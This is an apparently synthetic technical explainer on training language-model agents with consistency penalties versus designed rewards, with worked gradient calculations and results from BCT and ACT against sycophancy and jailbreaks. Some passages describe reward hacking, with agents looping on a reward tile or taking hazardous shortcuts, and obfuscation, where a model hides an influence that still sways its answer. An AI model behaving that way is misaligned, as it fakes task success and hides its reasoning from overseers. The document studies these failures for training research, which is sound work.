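# Consistency penalties and designed rewards for training language-model agents

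## Two ways to build a behavioural constraint into training

Consistency penalties and designed rewards are two ways to train a language model to follow a behavioural constraint, for example that its answer to a factual question should not depend on which answer the user seems to favour. A consistency penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the model's behaviour differs more between inputs it should treat the same way. A designed reward is a scoring rule, written by people, that is used in reinforcement learning to make a chosen behaviour more frequent. Developers apply both to agents, which are language models that act through tools, and sometimes combine them in one training run.

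### Policies, losses, rewards and agents

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates a response by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses or actions given an input. This matters because much of what developers want to know about behaviour is a rate, which no single response can show. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, give the example of a model that picks an answer on 40% of samples when given a hint towards it and on 5% without the hint.

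Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy on worked examples. Each example pairs an input x with a response y that the developer wants, and the loss, summed over the examples, is

loss = − Σ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. With natural logarithms, a response of probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a response of probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so a lower loss means that the wanted responses have become likelier.

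In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own response instead of learning from a worked one. A procedure scores the response, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that imitates human ratings. Training aims to maximise the expected value of R(x, y), where R is the reward and y is the response the policy produces. A single sampled response, or a single sampled sequence of an agent's steps, is called a rollout.

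Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that both objectives score each input separately. Neither has a term comparing the model's behaviour across inputs. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes can give responses that each look sensible, and the fault shows only when someone compares two of them.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps and sees the results. Its prompt holds the user's request, any earlier turns, and an interface, which is a list of tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. At each step the agent either calls a tool or replies without calling one. Depending on the tools, it may run code, edit files or look something up.

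*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) gives the example of a weather agent that has learned to fetch forecasts through a tool called "forecast". If the provider renames the tool "outlook", the agent fails, even though the description, arguments and task are unchanged. During training, a policy that read the tool descriptions and a policy that looked for the familiar name made the same calls and earned the same reward, so nothing in the objective favoured reading the descriptions. Such changes are routine, since providers revise their tools and registries combine tools from different servers.

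### The consistency penalty

In its general form the penalty is an expected distance. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write it as

consistency loss = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions or treatments of the same input x, f is some aspect of the model's behaviour, and d measures how far apart the two results are. The developer usually adds this to the ordinary task loss:

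total loss = task loss + λ × consistency loss

The penalty weight λ sets how much the constraint counts relative to the task. The task loss is necessary because, as Africa and Mani write, "consistency is not the same as correctness". Consistency alone has trivial solutions. A weather agent that never calls any tool, for example, behaves identically under every tool name but is useless.

Anyone who writes a consistency penalty has to choose which inputs to pair, what to compare, which distance to use, and which side is the target.

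When developers pair two inputs, they are judging that the difference between them should not matter. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) pairs questions with copies in which the user suggests an answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) also pairs harmful requests with copies wrapped in jailbreak text, which is worded to get round a model's refusals. If the judgement is wrong, the penalty trains the model to ignore something it needs. For tools, Tajdini and colleagues require that the tool that solves the task is still on the list and still solves it.

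A consistency penalty can compare whole responses, as in the work of Chua and colleagues, the network's internal activations, which Irpan and colleagues also tried, or the probability of each available action. The choice matters for the weather agent because the correct call contains the tool's name, so a word-for-word comparison would penalize the right answer after the tool is renamed. Pres and colleagues distinguish invariance, where the output should stay the same, from equivariance, where a known change in the input should produce a matching change in the output. Renaming a tool requires equivariance. Tajdini and colleagues handle this by recording which new name belongs to which old tool and comparing the probabilities of the tools themselves.

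The distance depends on what the developer compares. Squared differences suit activations. For probability distributions a common choice is the KL divergence, defined as

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

with the sum running over the possible actions a. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the weather agent calls its forecast tool with probability 0.9 under the old name and replies without a call otherwise, and that under the new name the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. With the new-name distribution as p and the old one as q, the KL divergence is about 0.51. If training brings the new-name probability up to 0.8, the divergence drops to about 0.04. The order of the two matters: swapping p and q in the first case gives about 0.37.

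Reinforcement learning on language models often already includes a KL term, which *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes as keeping the trained model close to its starting version. This term compares two models on the same input, whereas a consistency penalty compares one model on two inputs. An agent could therefore stay very close to its starting version and still fail on every renamed tool, if the starting version failed on them too.

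Finally, the developer has to decide which behaviour training should change. Irpan and colleagues and Tajdini and colleagues both use a stop-gradient to treat the model's behaviour on a reference input (the clean or standard version) as a constant, so that only its behaviour on the perturbed input (the altered version) has to change. Without the stop-gradient, training could shift both behaviours towards each other, and the weather agent might become less willing to use its tool under the old name. However, the target is only as good as the model's existing behaviour on the reference input. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes existing good behaviour more robust but does not teach new good behaviour.

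Most of these parts are older than chat models. Consistency training was developed in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) paraphrased unlabelled texts by translating them into another language and back, then penalised the classifier when its predictions on the paraphrase and the original differed. They gave the penalty a weight λ, mostly set to 1, and used a fixed copy of the model to produce the prediction on the original, which served as the target. With 20 labelled film reviews they reached an error rate of 4.20%, better than the leading model trained on 25,000. They wanted to make better use of scarce labels; Chua and colleagues later used the same idea to make a language model's reasoning independent of hints in the prompt.

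### The designed reward

A designed reward comes from outside the model. Someone writes a rule that scores each finished rollout, for example giving 1 if the weather agent called the right tool with the right city and date, and 0 otherwise. The rule can be a program or an instruction to another language model acting as judge. Reinforcement learning can use the score without a formula linking it to the model's probabilities, whereas a consistency penalty has to be such a formula. Developers can also add components to a reward to steer behaviour along the way, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls reward shaping.

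The standard worry about any designed reward is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines this, for agents with tools, as getting high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. The classic case is a boat-racing game that rewarded the player for collecting items as well as for winning. The trained agent circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

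Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt a small version of the race as a text grid. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the grid, repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile, collected the reward and stepped straight back. It continued although its reasoning included a remark that it was going back and forth. The loop is a slightly imperfect example because it did not earn the most visible reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07 against GPT-5-mini's 9.43, and also scored far better on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Another grid shows a clearer gap between the visible reward and the hidden measure. The agents took a short cut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini collected a visible reward of 28.09 but scored 13.39 on the hidden measure.

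### Training the weather agent each way

To train the weather agent with a penalty, a developer takes a request such as "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" and builds two prompts that list the same tool under different names, "forecast" in one and "outlook" in the other. The developer runs the model on both and records the probability of calling each tool and of replying without a call. Because the developer renamed the tool, they know which entries in the two lists match. They add the KL divergence between the matched distributions to the loss and hold the "forecast" distribution fixed, so each update moves the "outlook" probabilities towards it. The task loss keeps the agent calling the right tool.

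There are at least two ways to design a reward. The simpler one gives the agent many interfaces with different names and rewards a correct call under each. The agent attempts each request several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The objective doesn't compare interfaces with one another. Tajdini and colleagues object that an agent can therefore fit every training variant and still rely on a shortcut that fails on a new kind of change.

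The other design rewards consistency directly. The developer samples many rollouts under each name, computes how often the agent uses the forecast tool in each group, and rewards the "outlook" rollouts that pull their group's rate towards the "forecast" rate. Imran and colleagues do something similar for hinted answers. Penalties and rewards can therefore have the same goal, but they differ in how the training signal reaches the model. Pres and colleagues treat consistency as one objective that a developer may optimise in several ways, including policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

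### Reasons for preferring one or the other

Researchers have argued for each approach, but few studies compare the two directly, and most of those use models of 20 billion parameters or fewer. It therefore seems best to treat the arguments below as claims to test.

One argument for a penalty is that it gives a graded signal. If the weather agent has a 60% chance of choosing the renamed tool, a single rollout scored 0 or 1 shows only whether the agent chose it that time, whereas the penalty is computed from the 60% itself. Tajdini and colleagues stress that in their method each rollout contributes its whole action distribution at every decision, so it carries information about tools the agent did not call.

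Penalties also need little supervision. Chua and colleagues needed no correct answers, because they used the model's response to the unhinted question as the target. Irpan and colleagues say their approach also saves developers from rewriting responses or tuning complicated reward functions. They worry that fixed training sets go stale, because the developer's guidelines have changed since the responses were written or because an older, weaker model produced them. Generating fresh targets with the current model avoids relying on a weaker one, and the targets will match the new guidelines as long as the model already follows them on clean prompts.

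The third claim is that a penalty leaves no separate score to game. According to the survey on modular reinforcement learning, each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Tajdini and colleagues put their consistency terms in the loss instead, "so agreement cannot substitute for correct calls". This looks too strong as a general statement, because the total loss is still a sum. With a large enough λ, an agent could lower it by agreeing with itself more while making fewer correct calls. Whether that happens in practice depends on λ and the task loss.

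The main argument for a reward is that a developer can score anything in a finished rollout that a program, a judge or a person can check, including properties with no usable formula in terms of the model's probabilities. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) wanted a model's stated rules for refusing requests to predict its actual refusals. Checking whether a plain-English rule fits a response requires a judgement about two finished texts, and no gradient passes through that judgement, so they had a panel of language-model judges score the fit and trained on the scores. The earlier position paper by Pres and colleagues argues that judging whether two responses are consistent is often much easier than writing the consistent response.

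A reward can also target a single behaviour, as when Imran and colleagues base it only on how often the model follows a hint. This leaves the rest of the response free, including any mention of the hint in the reasoning. They argue that matching whole responses also puts pressure on what the model says about the hint, and can produce obfuscation, where the model stops mentioning an influence that still affects its answer. Their method reduced hint-following with 64 training questions, where response matching needed at least 2,000, but it took a lot of computation, because it sampled 128 rollouts for each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in all.

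## How each approach produces a gradient

Training changes a model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, in many small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased. It then moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Consistency penalties and designed rewards both have to supply a gradient, and for some constraints they supply the same one. The software differentiates a penalty's formula directly, while for a reward developers usually estimate the gradient from sampled rollouts and their scores, which is called a policy gradient.

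### The two derivations

Take the weather agent at a single decision. For each available action a, the model computes a raw score z(a), known as a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

with the sum running over all available actions b. The logits depend smoothly on the parameters, so software can apply the chain rule backwards from the loss to every parameter. This is automatic differentiation, or backpropagation.

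Let p be the agent's distribution on the perturbed input and q its distribution on the reference input, which the developer treats as a constant. The penalty is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ). Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the product rule gives

∇KL = Σ ∇p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ) + Σ ∇p(a)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the last sum is 0. This leaves a sum over the actions, and every number in it comes from the model.

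For a reward, the quantity to raise is the expected score, Σ p(y) R(y), where y runs over all possible responses. The score R does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient is Σ ∇p(y) R(y). Nobody can evaluate this sum, because there are far too many responses. However, ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

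∇E[R] = E[ R(y) ∇log p(y) ]

The developer samples some rollouts, multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its score, and averages the results. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, and *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) lists REINFORCE, a term common in reinforcement learning, as another name for it. *DiCE* (2018) presents it as the method to use when the gradient of the scored function is unavailable or does not exist.

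The same derivation covers an agent whose rollout includes tool results. The rollout's probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its own actions and the environment's probabilities for what the tools return. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters. A developer can therefore train an agent that calls a live weather service without knowing how the service works.

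The two gradients are equal when the score to be lowered is log( p(a) / q(a) ) for the sampled action, because the average of this score times ∇log p(a) is exactly the penalty gradient above. The penalty then differs from the reward only in that it sums over all the actions instead of sampling some of them. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes the full sum as an integrated version of the sampled estimate, with strictly lower variance.

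### One decision in numbers

Suppose the agent calls its forecast tool with probability 0.9 under the old name and 0.6 under the new one, and otherwise replies without a call. Then q = (0.9, 0.1) and p = (0.6, 0.4). The log-ratio log(p/q) is −0.405 for calling and 1.386 for replying, so the divergence is 0.6 × (−0.405) + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.311.

Raising the logit for calling raises the probability of calling at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and lowers the probability of replying at the same rate. The exact gradient of the divergence with respect to that logit is therefore 0.24 × (−0.405 − 1.386) = −0.430. Because the gradient is negative, raising the logit reduces the divergence. A gradient descent step of size 1 on both logits would raise the probability of calling from 0.6 to about 0.78.

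The policy gradient uses the log-ratio as a penalty on whichever action the agent samples. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the same logit is 0.4 for calling and −0.6 for replying. Multiplying the log-ratio by this derivative gives a one-sample gradient of −0.405 × 0.4 = −0.162 if the agent calls, or 1.386 × (−0.6) = −0.832 if it replies.

| Method | Value if the agent calls | Value if it replies | Mean | Standard deviation |
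|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | −0.430 | −0.430 | −0.430 | 0 |
| One-sample policy gradient | −0.162 | −0.832 | −0.430 | 0.33 |
| The same with a baseline of 0.311 | −0.287 | −0.645 | −0.430 | 0.18 |

The baseline in the last row is a constant that the developer subtracts from every cost before multiplying. Subtracting it doesn't change the mean, because ∇log p(a) averages to zero under the policy, but it can reduce the spread. The constant here is the mean cost, which is the divergence, and Tang and Munos call this choice near-optimal. With only two actions, a baseline of 0.67 would remove the noise entirely, since both values would become −0.430, but with more actions a single constant generally can't do that.

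A developer who has to sample does not know the mean cost. One substitute is a leave-one-out baseline, which for each sample is the average cost of the other samples in the batch. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

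Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation by √n. With the mean cost as baseline, it takes about 17 samples to bring the noise in this example down to a tenth of the gradient. The number of samples needed grows as training succeeds. Once the agent calls the renamed tool with probability 0.85, the exact gradient has shrunk to −0.059, but the standard deviation with the same baseline is still 0.12, so the same relative precision takes about 380 samples. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) applies a related ratio of expected gradient to sampling noise to individual tokens and uses it to choose which ones to train on.

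So at one decision with known probabilities, the exact sum removes noise that sampling leaves in. We can't conclude much about long tasks from this, because they have too many possible sequences to sum over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Long tasks also have a source of noise that a single decision doesn't, because one final score has to be shared among hundreds or thousands of actions, most of which may have had little to do with it.

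### Where differentiation stops

The main obstacle is sampling. A small change in the parameters changes each token's probability smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to another, so it has no useful derivative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic differentiation cannot pass through this step. Instead of raising an error, the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed and differentiates whatever formula follows.

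A developer can get this wrong without noticing. In the example above, they might sample one action, compute log( p / q ) for it and differentiate the result. The derivative is +0.4 if the agent calls the tool and −0.6 if it replies. These actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the derivative averages to zero. The update is therefore pure noise, even though log( p / q ) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Tang and Munos found such losses in several open-source projects. In their test with 100 actions, training this way increased the divergence.

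Another popular estimate adds q / p − 1 to the log-ratio, which usually makes it less noisy. In the example, differentiating this estimate gives −0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. That is less noisy than either policy-gradient estimate, but the average is wrong because it is the gradient of KL(q ‖ p), which swaps the two distributions. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a KL term tying each model to its starting version. Differentiating the sampled log-ratio made training unstable at several penalty weights. Differentiating the other estimate was stable, but the unbiased version, which uses the log-ratio as a penalty in the policy gradient, produced better models. A developer who estimates a consistency penalty from sampled tokens can also make the mistake of differentiating the estimate directly.

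Tool results block differentiation as well, since a weather service or a compiler provides no derivative of its output with respect to the agent's parameters. Parsers also block it. The output of a program that extracts the last number from a response, or checks whether a call has valid arguments, stays the same under most small changes to the text and jumps under others. A judge model is a neural network and therefore differentiable internally, but its input is sampled text and its verdict is usually text too, so gradients can't pass through the input or, usually, the output.

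Even without tools or judges, there is the problem of many reasoning traces leading to one answer. Suppose the weather agent writes a paragraph of reasoning before it acts. Thousands of different paragraphs can end in the same tool call, and the overall probability of the call is the sum of the probabilities of all of them:

P(answer z) = Σ p(y), over all traces y that end in z

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study training objectives that depend only on this answer distribution. These objectives require the sum over all traces that lead to an answer, and nobody can list those traces. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the sum because it raises the probability of one observed trace. Sampling traces is possible, but Mohri, Schneider and Wu expect extreme variance, since the method has to credit the trace it drew without information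 about how the alternatives would have done.

Their solution introduces a target distribution t over answers and scores each trace by log t(z), where z is the answer it reaches. The average of log t over answers equals its average over sampled traces, so the method avoids the intractable sum. It alternates between updating the target and training the policy with GRPO on these scores, so it still relies on a policy gradient. Mohri (2026), in a talk with the same title as the paper, presented a synthetic test with 10,000 traces and 10 answers. The method reached 100% accuracy, while plain REINFORCE levelled off at about 80%. Both methods use sampling, so the test shows how much a better-shaped score can help a policy gradient but provides no evidence about differentiable penalties.

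The talk also covered a bias in scores of this kind. If a developer estimates an answer's probability t from the K answers in a group, the logarithm of the observed frequency is too low on average, by roughly (1 − t) / (2Kt). With K = 16, the logarithm is underestimated by about 0.03 for an answer with a true probability of 0.5 and by about 0.28 for one with a probability of 0.1, so the estimation error itself discourages rare answers. Mohri reports that a precomputed correction raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on the MathQA benchmark from 57.0% to 62.3%. A policy gradient is unbiased only for the score the developer actually uses, so any reward computed from frequencies in a group, including rate-matching rewards, needs a similar check.

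### What the stop-gradient does

The stop-gradient on the reference behaviour keeps the value of q in the formula but sets its derivative to zero. Without the stop-gradient, the penalty in the example would also have a gradient of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.30 in the logit for calling the tool under the old name, so each update would make the agent less likely to call "forecast".

However, a stop-gradient does not freeze the reference behaviour, because the same parameters produce both distributions. An update aimed at the agent's behaviour with the renamed tool can also change its behaviour under the original name. If the target is the current model, as it is for Tajdini and colleagues, the target can drift during training. A frozen copy of the starting model would prevent this, but the target would never improve.

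Stop-gradients also make policy gradients easy to implement. Tang and Munos give the correct loss for a sampled KL term as

sg( log( p(y) / q(y) ) ) × log p(y)

where sg marks the stop-gradient. The software differentiates only the log-probability on the right, and the result is the cost times ∇log p(y), as the derivation requires. A reward works the same way with −R(y) in place of the log-ratio. Backpropagation is therefore part of both approaches, and in reward training it simply never passes through the score. A reward that compares two sampled texts can be one-sided as well: in *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues keep the log-probability term for either the explanation or the behaviour and drop the other.

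### Differentiating one decision at a time

A common way around the sampling problem is to let the agent generate its text, then compute the exact divergence between the two distributions over the next action at each decision. Differentiating these divergences and adding up the results gives a gradient. Tajdini and colleagues state the restriction: "Gradients flow through these probabilities but not through the sampling."

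Most of the analysis of this shortcut comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher model on that text. The mathematics carries over if the model's own behaviour on the reference input, held constant, takes the teacher's place. Over a whole sequence, the divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step t, written KLₜ. Its full gradient, following Tang and Munos, has two parts:

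∇KL(sequence) = E[ Σ ∇KLₜ ] + E[ Σ ∇log p(yₜ) × (sum of KL at all later steps) ]

The shortcut keeps the part on the left and drops the part on the right, which accounts for how an action now changes the situations the agent meets later, and so how much disagreement follows. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) describes this omission as treating the distribution of visited prefixes as fixed, and *Compatibility Matters* (2026) describes it as moving the gradient inside the expectation. The agent still visits new states as training goes on, because it generates fresh text with its updated parameters, but the calculation of each update leaves out that update's effect on which states the agent visits.

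The shortcut misses how an earlier decision affects later disagreement. Suppose the agent first looks up the city's coordinates with probability 0.5 under both interfaces. If it looks them up, its next decision differs between the interfaces by a KL divergence of 0.5. If it doesn't, its next decision is identically distributed under both. The shortcut gives a gradient of zero for the first decision because the lookup probability is the same under both interfaces. The full gradient of the penalty with respect to the lookup logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so minimizing the penalty makes the agent less likely to look up the coordinates.

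For a consistency constraint, the developer may not want this push, because the agent would learn to avoid situations in which it is inconsistent instead of learning to behave consistently in them. The full objective sums over steps, so an agent could also reduce it by finishing early. But some first steps are bad because of where they lead, and the token-by-token objective cannot teach the agent to avoid those, which is why *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls it myopic.

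The shortcut has lower variance than the exact sequence gradient but is biased relative to the sequence objective. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) describes the choice with a number γ that sets how much each action's update depends on later feedback, where γ = 1 gives the exact sequence gradient and γ = 0 gives the shortcut. For a sequence of T tokens, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives worst-case variance bounds that grow as T² for the shortcut and T⁴ for the sequence-level estimate, though actual variance may grow more slowly. In that paper's toy experiment, increasing γ made training less stable, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted without settling on its target.

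Tang and Munos found the opposite ranking in a larger test. They distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one on 7,500 mathematics prompts, with four samples per gradient estimate. The full sequence gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss. Two ways of lowering its variance helped further: using a leave-one-out baseline, and dropping the terms that credit an action with earlier penalties. The full gradient is probably worth using when the two distributions start far apart and the developer can keep its variance low. Neither experiment involved an agent with tools, so it remains unclear which gradient works better for long agent tasks.

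Developers can also combine the two. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) sum exactly over the next token at each step of a sampled text, but keep the gradient term for the probability of sampling that text. They prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased and that its expected squared error is no larger than that of plain sampling.

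### Noise, cost and the objective itself

A differentiable objective might be better in three separate ways, so showing that an objective is differentiable is not enough to show that it is better. Its gradient might be less noisy, take less computation, or point towards something closer to what the developer wants.

There is a good case that penalties reduce gradient noise at the level of a single decision. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) states that estimating the divergence from one sampled token is unbiased but can make updates noisy and unstable. Amini and colleagues measured how much it helps to sum over every possible next token instead, using GPT-2 models that write film reviews. For a divergence of about 6.76, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11. They then trained 18 models with each kind of gradient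 estimate, aiming for positive reviews while staying close to the starting model. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the exact sums. Summing removes only part of the noise, because the text before each token is still sampled.

A differentiable function can also give a very noisy gradient. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* notes that the pathwise derivative estimator, which differentiates the scored function through the sample itself, has high variance when the function is rough. This happens in many problems that unfold over time, where small early changes have large later effects.

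Amini and colleagues argue that computing the exact sum does not increase the order of the running time, because the model already computes a score for every token in its vocabulary whenever it generates one. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which trains agents, still uses only the sampled token, because the full-vocabulary version does not fit in memory during the backward pass. Some methods compromise by summing over only the most likely tokens.

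A penalty on tool choice avoids most of this computation because it sums over only the few tools on the list and the option of not calling one. Tajdini and colleagues need no extra generation when they hold a response fixed and compare decisions along it. But when they let the agent reason afresh under the second interface, they need another group of rollouts for every prompt, four in their main experiments. A reward for the same comparison would also need those rollouts, so in that case the penalty saves little generation.

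Whether the objective is the right one depends on neither of these. The estimate that gave −0.30 in the worked example was differentiable, took little compute and had low variance, but its gradient was for the wrong divergence. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model that stayed close to its starting version, the correct and reversed divergences gave similar results. But when they distilled the much larger model, training with the reversed divergence did little to reduce the intended one.

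A more serious version of this problem arises when a developer picks a quantity because it has a formula. The probability of a complete response is easy to differentiate, so a developer may train the agent to reproduce its reference response word for word, even if only the final tool call should stay the same. A reward for the call alone gives a noisier gradient, but one that targets the actual goal. If the goal is to preserve the choice of tool at a given point in the text, the formula measures nearly what the developer wants, and the penalty looks like the better method. If the goal concerns how often the agent makes a choice overall after reasoning freely, the developer has to sample responses or accept an incomplete gradient.

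A clean test would compare using the same measure of agreement as a differentiable penalty and as a reward, with the same rollouts and task loss. The ablations by Tajdini and colleagues compare training with and without the penalty, so they can show that an agreement objective helps, but not that differentiating it works better than using it as a reward.

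## Penalties that match responses or activations across prompts

Most tests of consistency penalties on chat models have studied two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to give matching written responses to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the model's internal activations as it reads the two versions of the prompt. The tests mostly concern jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

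### How BCT works

Before training begins, a developer samples a response from the model to a reference prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and saves it. They add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user likes answer A, and fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue. If the saved response contains reasoning that leads to B, the model learns to write the same reasoning even when the user leans towards A.

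Let x₀ be the reference prompt, x the perturbed prompt, p₀ the frozen starting model and p the model in training. For one saved response y, sampled from p₀( · | x₀), the loss is

BCT loss = − log p(y | x)

This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't look like a comparison between two distributions. The comparison appears when we average over all the responses that the starting model might have given. Adding and subtracting Σ p₀(y | x₀) log p₀(y | x₀) gives

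average loss = − Σ p₀(y | x₀) log p(y | x) = KL( p₀( · | x₀) ‖ p( · | x) ) + H

where H = − Σ p₀(y | x₀) log p₀(y | x₀) is the entropy of the starting model's responses, a measure of how varied they are. The starting model is frozen, so H is a constant and its gradient is zero. Minimising the BCT loss is therefore the same as minimising a KL divergence between the model's behaviour on the two prompts.

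Suppose we count only the final answer, and the starting model answers B with probability 0.9 on the reference prompt and 0.5 when the user favours A. The divergence is 0.368 and the entropy is 0.325, so the average loss is their sum, 0.693. Even with perfect consistency, the loss would still be 0.325, so a developer can't tell from the training loss alone how much inconsistency remains.

Freezing the starting model also avoids the sampling problem that Tang and Munos found in other KL losses. The responses come from a distribution that training doesn't change, so differentiating log p(y | x) for a sampled response gives the right gradient on average. The estimate is still noisy if the developer saves only one response per prompt. The identity holds only if the developer keeps every response. If they discard some, such as those that fail to refuse a harmful request, the target becomes the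 starting model's distribution over the responses that remain.

The model practises continuing text it wrote without the cue, so it gets little practice at recovering after the cue has led it into a bad opening. Another drawback is obfuscation, which Imran and colleagues observed after training with BCT.

### The original experiment

Chua and colleagues introduced BCT in 2024 using GPT-3.5-Turbo, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They built 10,000 training examples from multiple-choice questions, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. The user suggested a random option, which was sometimes correct, so the model learned that the suggestion was uninformative. Always suggesting a wrong answer could have taught it to contradict the user. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions, answered by the same model, to preserve its general behaviour.

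The main measure was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed towards it. On question sets kept out of training, this difference fell from 23% to 3%. It fell to 16% in a control model fine-tuned on its own responses to prompts without cues, so further fine-tuning explains less than half of the improvement.

Chua and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias that the training had not included. The average bias rate fell from 43% to 27%, against 38% for the control, but the results varied widely between kinds. When a user replied "Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the rate at which the model changed its answer fell from 50% to 17%. An argument for a wrong option still worked nearly as well as before (67% to 59%), and the effect of swapping the order of two options hardly changed (51% to 49%). They suggest that order effects are harder to train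 away because the prompt contains no cue text to ignore. When the training cue had a single wording, 80% of the bias on the untrained kinds remained, compared with 63% when the cue was paraphrased.

### How ACT works

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in a prompt, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. The numbers, or activations, at one position depend on all the tokens before it, so "What is 2+2?" produces different activations after a remark about answer A than it does on its own.

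Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether removing this difference would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a prompt with a cue and replaced its activations with those from the reference prompt, a technique called activation patching. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching a single layer reached only 65%, so they chose to match every layer.

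ACT trains the model to produce the patched activations itself. Let h(l, t, x) be the activations at layer l and token position t when the model in training reads x, and h₀ the same for the starting model. The loss is

ACT loss = mean over l and t of ‖ h(l, t, x) − sg( h₀(l, t, x₀) ) ‖²

where sg is the stop-gradient and ‖ · ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The target comes from the frozen starting model, so it cannot drift.

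ACT matches activations at every layer of the network, but only over part of the prompt. Irpan and colleagues found that training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge, so they used the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. If the cue comes before the question, this run includes the question and the answer options. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the run may include only the few formatting tokens that close every prompt. They report that ACT still helped against such jailbreaks, though less.

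ACT requires no sampled responses, so its gradient for a given pair of prompts is exact. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a developer using a commercial fine-tuning service may not have. A low ACT loss also doesn't guarantee the same response to both prompts, because the matched positions exclude the cue and the model can still use the cue while writing. Irpan and colleagues give this and plain factual errors as possible reasons patching failed in the remaining 14% of cases.

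### Comparing the two on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then a frontier model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They compared the methods with two baselines. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred response was the model's answer to the reference prompt, and the other was its answer to the perturbed prompt. The second, the stale-data baseline, was supervised fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, taken from the original BCT work.

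They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that, on validation data, best balanced resisting the cue with staying useful. The test questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Untrained | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
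|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
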